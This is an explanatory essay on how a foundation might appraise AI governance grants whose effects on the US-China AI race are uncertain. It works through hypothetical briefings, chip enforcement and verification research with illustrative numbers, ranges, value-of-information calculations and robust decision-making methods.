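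Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, wrote in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (around the end of 2020) that it was often unsure whether achieving a policy goal would be good or bad. For example, stricter AI regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might give an advantage to states with lower safety standards. The funder had this problem more often in governance than in some of its other work, such as technical research on AI alignment.

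A footnote compares two grants of $1 million. The first has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing, so its expected value is 40. The second has the same chance of producing 100 units but also a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm:

0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 20

The possible harm halves the second grant's value. An assessor who counted the possible benefit but dismissed the harm as impossible to estimate would value the grant at 40, the same as the first. If both the benefit and the harm came through the race, an assessor who left out both would value it at zero.

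Open Philanthropy wrote that this kind of uncertainty was often enough for it to give a goal low priority. It preferred to fund research into which goals would help, along with training and advice for people in the field. This approach does not inherently favour hawks or doves, but it does favour projects that postpone the choice between them. It also requires some estimate of the chance of harm, which an assessor who leaves out race effects says she lacks.

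These few documents, most of them about a single policy, can't show how common either form of omission is. Grant announcements are often too brief to help. For example, Open Philanthropy's page on a $67,000 planning grant to Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation explains in one sentence that the money is for exploring projects on AI accidents amid technological competition.

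### Asking why nobody knows

An assessor who sets a race effect aside usually says that nobody knows which way it goes. One entry in the 2026 competition on cluelessness argues that she should first ask why nobody knows. It accepts bracketing, or setting aside effects whose direction is unknown, but objects that institutions influence which effects people can judge. Sometimes the direction is still uncertain after careful investigation. In other cases, nobody has paid for the research, or those who control access have refused it. The entry would allow bracketing only in the first case.

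Its example is animal welfare. Researchers have studied whether crabs and lobsters suffer when cooks boil them alive, but have paid less attention to how the animals fare in storage and transport. This gap may only reflect which questions the industry and research funders found useful, so it doesn't show that storage and transport are harmless.

Chip controls show a similar contrast. The Institute for Progress could estimate the American lead in detail because companies report sales and analysts forecast production. But the studies of export restrictions described earlier did not measure whether Chinese developers became less careful. Researchers could start by comparing the safety tests that Chinese companies published before and after a restriction, or by interviewing engineers who have left those companies. The results would be imperfect, since companies can test without publishing and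 former employees may hold grudges, but they would still help assessors, who now have almost no evidence on this question.

Governments may already hold some of the missing information. A US House bill would give the State Department's intelligence bureau 360 days to report on the impact and effectiveness of the chip controls, with help from the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill says Americans would benefit from public disclosure of "real-world data and impact analysis". If officials have such data but haven't published it, outsiders are wrong to call all of the missing information unknowable.

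Ignorance of race effects can also suit people who benefit from a particular story about the race. Transformer describes research into how the technology industry has used the idea of a race with China to promote export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Companies that gain from those policies have little reason to fund studies that might undermine the case for them. The same suspicion should apply to cooperative projects, since an organisation that depends on grants for US-China dialogues may not be eager to learn whether dialogues help a state that cheats.

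The entry's distinction has limits. Some ignorance about race effects is genuine, because nobody can observe what Beijing would have done had Washington never imposed controls. And if a foundation must decide next month, it doesn't help that someone could have done the research last year. An assessor could also dismiss any inconvenient uncertainty as the product of biased institutions. She can guard against this by trying to describe a study that would narrow the uncertainty and estimating its cost. If she can describe a cheap one, she has a reason to commission it before setting the effect aside. If neither she nor anyone she consults can think of one, the ignorance is more likely to be genuine.

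### If a lead makes the race safer

Supporters of hawkish projects can also object to leaving out race effects. If a lead reduces danger, leaving them out ignores the main benefit of chip enforcement, just as it ignores that of verification research. In the early model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a large enough lead eliminates the risk of disaster. An assessor who accepted that model would think the method was biased against hawkish projects.

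The strength of this complaint depends on what the leading country would do with its lead. Suppose a lead reduces danger only if that country spends the extra time on safety, and that the first table assumed a 40% chance of this. The benefit of 8 units for chip enforcement is then 40% of 20 units. If the chance changes, the table's figures for effects on the lead change in proportion, while those for fear and haste stay the same.

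| Project | 10% chance | 40% chance | 70% chance | Race effects left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Chip enforcement | −3 | 3 | 9 | 2 |
| (b) Threat briefing | −3.5 | −2 | −0.5 | 4 |
| (c) Verification research | 8.25 | 6 | 3.75 | 1 |
| (d) Audit law | 7 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

If the chance is 70%, chip enforcement is the best of the four projects, and leaving out race effects undervalues it by 7 units and ranks it third. If the chance is 10%, it is harmful, and leaving out race effects overvalues it by 5 units. With these numbers, it becomes the best project once the chance exceeds about 51%. The briefing is harmful in all three cases and would be worth backing only if the chance were above 80%. So the hawkish complaint supports projects that create a substantial lead much more than projects whose largest effect is to alarm people.

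There is some reason to doubt that a country leading in AI would be likely to use its lead to be more careful. All the benefits that the Institute for Progress attributes to a computing advantage involve building or using more AI, and none involves releasing it more cautiously. Rendall and colleagues report that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for reaching artificial general intelligence first, which would use the lead to go faster. However, developers can use the same chips for safety research, and a serious accident might persuade a government to slow down while it still had a lead.

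A lead might also be valuable even if the leader never slowed down, because it could stop an authoritarian government from gaining lasting control through superintelligence. If this benefit added 4 units to the value of chip enforcement, enforcement would be worth 7 units at a 40% chance, which is more than verification research. But the benefit requires the lead to last. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can guarantee the United States would win a race, and they cite analysts who think espionage would soon erase any advantage.

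A lead can also create danger. According to Rendall and colleagues, a state that fears a rival's AI could soon disable its nuclear weapons might be quicker to attack in a crisis, even if the fear were mistaken. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. If he is right, a lead would give its holder less power over the rival, and the rival's leaders would be less afraid if they understood this. A hawk who counts the lead as a benefit therefore also has to estimate the fear it causes.

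## Carrying out an appraisal that includes race effects

Suppose a foundation is deciding whether to fund the threat briefing in example (b), which would tell officials how strong a rival's AI has become, to persuade them to adopt security rules for laboratories. Nobody else plans to give the briefing. If the foundation declines, it will keep the money for another year, an outcome scored as zero. The comparison of the four projects used a single figure for each effect and gave the briefing a total of −2. The appraisal below uses ranges instead, but its numbers are also invented for illustration.

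### Listing the channels

The assessor first writes down each route by which the briefing could do good or harm, and decides where it belongs.

| Channel | Where it belongs |
|---|---|
| Laboratories guard their models better, so criminals steal fewer | Direct benefit |
| A lagging state can't catch up by theft, so the leading state fears less for its lead | Race effect, good |
| Alarmed officials fund a faster programme, and the rival responds | Race effect, bad |
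| Companies cite the rival's strength to resist other safety rules | Race effect, bad |
| Chance decides which deputy attends and whom he meets on the way | Dropped |

The last channel is the only one that passes the mirror test, so it is the only one she drops. Her uncertainty about how officials will react isn't a reason to drop the third channel.

The fourth channel is easy to miss. Abiri quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said when announcing a 2025 hearing on "Winning the AI Race" that America should beat China through innovation and "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". A briefing that gets one security rule adopted by describing AI development as a race could therefore help opponents defeat several other rules.

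### Setting the ranges

For each quantity, the assessor asks what would have to be true for it to take the lowest or highest value she finds credible. The sizes g and h already allow for the chance that the briefing changes nothing.

| Quantity | Range | Reason for the low end | Reason for the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct benefit, D | 3 to 5 | Laboratories comply slowly | Laboratories comply quickly, and criminals have no easier target |
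| Probability that the race effect is good, p | 0.3 to 0.6 | Polls suggest that believing in a rival raises support for building | Officials have heard about the race for years, so the briefing adds little alarm |
| Size if good, g | 4 to 10 | The lagging state has other ways to learn the same secrets | Theft is its main way of catching up |
| Size if bad, h | 6 to 16 | Officials only bring forward money they would have spent anyway | The new programme continues even if the rival proves to be behind, as the American bomb project did |

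The total is D + p·g − (1 − p)·h, and the break-even probability is p* = (h − D)/(g + h). The assessor computes both three times, with every quantity at the least favourable end of its range, at the middle, and at the most favourable end.

| Case | D | p | g | h | Total | Break-even p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least favourable | 3 | 0.3 | 4 | 16 | −7.0 | 0.65 |
| Middle | 4 | 0.45 | 7 | 11 | 1.1 | 0.39 |
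| Most favourable | 5 | 0.6 | 10 | 6 | 8.6 | 0.06 |

With the worst possible sizes, even a p of 0.6 is too low to justify the briefing, while with the best possible sizes, even a p of 0.3 is more than enough. Arguing only about whether the briefing would help or hurt the race therefore can't settle this case.

She can find out which estimates matter most by starting from the middle case and changing one estimate at a time. Moving p across its range changes the total by 5.4 units, and moving h changes it by 5.5. Moving g changes it by only 2.7, and moving D by only 2. She would learn more by studying how officials respond to alarming briefings than by refining her estimate of how many thefts the rules would prevent.

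She should fund the briefing if the total is positive throughout her ranges and decline if it is negative throughout. The total could be negative throughout if she learned that the officials were already drafting a crash programme. She might then cap p at 0.3 and raise the bottom of the range for h to 12, which would make even the most favourable total −0.4. With the original ranges, both funding and declining are permissible under maximality, so she should consider delaying or redesigning the briefing before she chooses.

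### Delaying to learn more

Suppose the foundation could first pay researchers to interview officials who attended earlier briefings and check what those officials later funded, and that this study would identify the direction of the race effect correctly 70% of the time, whichever direction it was. In the middle case, the briefing is worth 4 + 7 = 11 if the race effect is good and 4 − 11 = −7 if it is bad.

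The study has a 0.45 × 0.7 = 0.315 chance of correctly predicting a good effect and a 0.55 × 0.3 = 0.165 chance of wrongly predicting one. If the foundation funds the briefing only when the study predicts a good effect, its expected gain is

0.315 × 11 − 0.165 × 7 = 2.31

Funding the briefing immediately is worth 1.1 units, so the study adds 1.21 units before subtracting its cost and the loss from delay. If the security rules would be useful for two years, a six-month delay loses a quarter of the direct benefit, or one unit. The foundation bears that loss only if it then funds the briefing, which happens 48% of the time, so the study is worth commissioning if it costs less than 1.21 − 0.48 = 0.73 units.

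A less accurate study may be worth nothing. If the study were right only 55% of the time, the briefing would still have a slightly positive expected value after a discouraging result, so the foundation would fund it whatever the researchers found and would have no reason to pay them. In this example, the study has to be right more than 56% of the time to affect the decision.

The study's value also depends on p. With the other quantities at their middle values, the 70% study is worth most, about 1.7 units before costs, when p is at the break-even value of 0.39. It is worth nothing when p is 0.6, because the foundation would again fund the briefing after either result. An assessor should therefore spend her research budget on projects whose credible values of p are close to break-even, provided somebody can study the question.

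### Presenting the rules as protection against theft or accident

The assessor can also change the project so that the estimates she is least sure of matter less. For example, the briefers could ask for the same security rules without describing a contest. They could instead explain how criminals steal models or how an employee might release one by mistake, since the same access controls guard against both.

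An experiment with American state legislators suggests that briefers wouldn't lose their audience by doing this. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. The emails emphasised either technological competition or the ethical implications of AI, and offered a story, expert information or just background on the organisation. The subjects included growing competition between the United States and China, and the arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error (LSE, *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024). Stories raised engagement by 34% and expert information by 28% compared with the background emails. Legislators engaged equally with the ethical and competitive framings.

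But Schiff and Schiff measured clicks and webinar attendance, and a legislator who clicks on a link may still vote against a rule. National security officials may also care more about rivals than state legislators do. Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026) reports that the race framing has support in both parties, so briefers who drop it may lose allies. The article also quotes Joe Khawam, a former State Department attorney, who calls the framing "incomplete".

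The assessor might allow for this cost by lowering D to between 2 and 4. Because the new briefing is less alarming, she might set p between 0.4 and 0.6 and h between 2 and 5. She might also lower g to between 3 and 7, since fewer laboratories would adopt rules strong enough to stop a foreign state. The total then runs from

2 + 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 5 = 0.2 to 4 + 0.6 × 7 − 0.4 × 2 = 7.4

At both ends of the range, the reframed briefing is better than keeping the money. It is 1.2 units worse than the original briefing in the most favourable case and 7.2 units better in the least favourable. The assessor reaches this result without knowing which way either version would push the race.

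But the briefers can't conceal what they know. If an official asks whether foreign spies are trying to steal models, they should answer truthfully, and their answer may bring the contest back into the discussion. So the assessor should ask to see the slides and the prepared answers before she lowers h.

### Working with audiences on both sides

The project could also brief officials and laboratories in the rival country about theft by criminals. If each government sees the other receiving the same advice, each has less reason to treat the other's new security rules as preparation for a contest.

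Suppose that 3 of the 11 units of harm in the middle case for the original briefing come from the rival's response, and that a parallel briefing would prevent those 3 units. The expected total rises by 0.55 × 3 = 1.65 units, to 2.75. The assessor then has to subtract the cost of a second team with the language skills and contacts to reach those officials. The team may also be accused of helping a rival, and inspectors under a later agreement may find it harder to monitor laboratories that are better at keeping secrets.

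Public opinion gives a hint about which rules to propose. In the survey reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international regulation of AI to national regulation. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference. Parallel national rules may therefore win support more easily in China and the United States than a single international system would. The survey doesn't show how officials would respond, or whether hearing the same message would make either government less afraid.

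### Pairing a hawkish project with a cooperative one

A foundation that funds the briefing could also fund verification research, hoping that one will do well if the other does badly. This works perfectly when the two race effects are exact opposites, as in the earlier coin-toss example, but the effects of real projects rarely are.

Suppose verification research has a direct benefit of 1 and a race effect of either +9 or −8. A fearful rival would respond badly to the briefing but would welcome a way to check on the other side. A rival that relies on theft and deception would lose from better security but might cheat on an agreement. The third row adds a rival that is both fearful and ready to cheat.

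| The rival | Briefing | Verification research | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fearful but honest | −7 | 10 | 3 |
| Calm but ready to steal and cheat | 11 | −7 | 4 |
| Fearful and ready to cheat | −7 | −7 | −14 |

Pairing protects the foundation against the first two kinds of rival but doubles its loss with the third. The pair is harmful in expectation if the third kind is more than about 18% to 22% likely, depending on how the remaining probability is split between the other two.

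The race effects also have to match in size. If the research had only a third of this race effect, the pair would lose 3 units against a fearful but honest rival. Timing can cause the same problem, since officials might fund a faster programme this year while a verification method takes five years to develop. The foundation also gains no protection by paying for research that another funder would have supported anyway.

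The table also adds the two effects together, but one project can weaken the other. For example, stricter chip enforcement might make a verification agreement harder to reach. Before relying on a pair of projects, the assessor should write down at least one plausible situation in which both go wrong and estimate how likely it is.

### Making the steps reversible

The foundation can limit how many officials hear a briefing before anyone knows how they will react, though it can't make those who heard it forget it.

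Suppose the briefers start with one of five agencies, and this first stage has a fifth of the benefits and harms. They then wait to see whether the agency tightens security or asks for money for a crash programme. If what they observe is as reliable as the 70% study, the expected value of the whole plan in the middle case is

0.2 × 1.1 + 0.8 × 2.31 = 2.07

This is nearly twice the value of briefing all five agencies at once. If the race effect is bad and the briefers stop in time, they lose 1.4 units instead of 7. But the other agencies improve their security later. Officials also talk to each other, so the first stage may have much more than a fifth of the effect.

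The foundation should decide in advance which reaction would make it stop, since people who have launched a project tend to find reasons to continue. In a study of decisions under uncertainty, the researchers David Robalino and Robert Lempert modelled a policy with a similar stopping rule, a technology subsidy that would end automatically once the technology had either taken hold or clearly failed.

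In this case, the assessor should recommend the reframed briefing and start with one agency. Reframing reduces the possible harm, and starting with one agency gives her a chance to find out if she has misjudged it.

### Robust decision-making

Researchers call a situation *deeply uncertain* when people can list plausible outcomes but can't agree on how likely they are, or don't know what to list. Lempert (2025) argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that advice based on predictions can undermine trust and lead to worse decisions in such situations. He and colleagues at the research organisation RAND developed *robust decision-making* around 2000 to find options that perform reasonably well across many plausible futures.

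*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes how Robalino and Lempert used the method to compare a carbon tax, subsidies for clean technology and a combination of the two. They built a computer model of people choosing energy technologies and ran it with 1,611 combinations of plausible assumptions. They then identified the five assumptions that mattered most and mapped the conditions under which each policy did best. The combination was better when serious climate damage and departures from standard economic assumptions were both at least moderately likely. Finally, they searched the remaining possibilities for counterexamples.

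Analysts also use early results to come up with new options. In a flood protection example from BSPS's *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, they might think of a different arrangement of walls and run the analysis again. Reframing the briefing is the same kind of step.

A small version of the appraisal doesn't require a computer model. Each of the four quantities has a low and a high end, which gives 16 combinations for each version of the briefing. The next table shows how many combinations meet each of three possible standards.

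| Option | Loses no more than 2 | Gains at least 1 | Gains at least 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original briefing | 12 | 10 | 1 |
| Reframed briefing | 16 | 15 | 0 |
| Keep the money | 16 | 0 | 0 |

Mogensen and Thorstad examine the rule of *robust satisficing*. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) explain in *What Makes A Good Decision?* that an assessor using this rule asks what outcome would be good enough, then seeks the option that achieves it in the widest set of circumstances. If she wants to lose no more than 2 units, the reframed briefing ties with keeping the money. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that she can break such ties on other grounds, for example by excluding any option that is worse than another in every case. The reframed briefing has a positive value in every case here, so she can exclude keeping the money.

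The choice of standard can change the answer. The original briefing is the only option that ever gains 8 units, so an assessor who would accept nothing less would choose it despite its possible harms. Robust decision-making usually judges an option by its *regret*, which is how much worse its result is than that of the best available option. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed standard, partly because a catastrophe is just as bad when no option could have prevented it.

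Their other reason is that the number of options shouldn't affect which one wins. In their example, 60% of voters favour a combined tax and subsidy and 40% favour a tax alone. If two versions of the combination split the 60% evenly, the tax wins with 40% against 30% for each version. An assessor who picks whichever option ranks first in the most scenarios could make the same mistake if they divide the reframed briefing into a "theft" version and an "accident" version. If they instead judge each option against a fixed standard, both versions can pass.

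Mogensen and Thorstad point out that nobody can yet observe whether the method leads to better long-run outcomes. They also grant that another way of combining the scenarios might be better, just as some voting systems might be better than approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable.

RAND's *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) also offers AI strategy advice of this kind. It compares six model strategies and identifies several "no-regret steps" to take first. An assessor should ask for whom these steps carry no regrets, because a step that suits every American strategy could still frighten a rival. If it would, the appraisal should count its race effect.

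### Do ranges only hide guesses?

A sceptic can object that the ends of a range are guesses too, so using a range replaces one unjustified number with two. A more technical version of the objection is that anyone who prefers an option because it passes in 15 out of 16 combinations seems to treat the combinations as equally likely, which brings back the precise probabilities that the method was meant to avoid.

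Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible reply, though they are unsure how persuasive it is. If the evidence doesn't single out any probability function, none of the functions in the set is the true one, so counting them isn't the same as assigning them probabilities. The reply is much less persuasive when an assessor counts possible states of the world, because exactly one of those is true. For example, an assessor who counts "fearful rival" and "calm rival" as one scenario each has in effect given each a probability of one half.

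She can avoid the problem by relying only on results that hold in every combination, such as the reframed briefing's advantage over keeping the money. But those results depend on where she set the ends of her ranges. With the other three quantities at their least favourable ends, the advantage disappears if h is above 5.3 (she assumed a maximum of 5) or if p is below 0.375 (she assumed a minimum of 0.4). She should report these turning points with her recommendation, so that a reader who disagrees with her range for h can see whether the disagreement matters.

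She can also say how confident she is in each range. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does something similar, using five levels of confidence from "very low" to "very high" and a separate scale of likelihood.

Some philosophers would still tell her to use her best estimates. John Broome recommends this for climate policy, though he admits that the evidence doesn't determine the probabilities. With middle values, the reframed briefing is worth 3 + 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 3.5 = 3.75, against 1.1 for the original, so his method leads to the same choice. When the two methods lead to different choices, she should find out which assumption causes the difference before picking a method.

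### Judging someone else's appraisal

An appraisal might read: "The briefing will improve security and preserve our lead. The rival's reaction could go either way, so we have left it out." This appraisal includes the lead but omits the reaction, without giving any reason to think that the possible reactions cancel out.

These signs suggest that an author has assumed symmetry without showing it:

| Sign | What to ask the author |
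|---|---|
| The appraisal says the project "might help or hurt" but names no mechanism | Who would do what differently, and why? |
| An unknown direction becomes a zero in the total | What makes the odds even and the two sizes equal? |
| Benefits need only be plausible, while harms need proof | What would the total be under one standard for both? |
| The author compares the project with a world without a race | What will happen if the funder says no? |
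| Each range stops just short of reversing the verdict | What rules out the next value? |
| A second project is supposed to cancel the harm | When would both projects go wrong? |
| The author says that nobody can know | What study would narrow the uncertainty, and what would it cost? |

An appraisal that rejects a project because it "could fuel the race" also needs a mechanism, a probability and a size for that effect. It should count the project's benefits by the same standard as its harms.

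A short appraisal may leave out some of the author's reasoning, so a missing explanation isn't proof of a mistake. The reader can still test the conclusion. Suppose the author values the briefing's security benefit at 4 units and its effect on the lead at 2. The recommendation then fails if the expected harm from the reactions of officials and the rival is more than 6 units. The reader can ask what evidence the author has that the harm is smaller.
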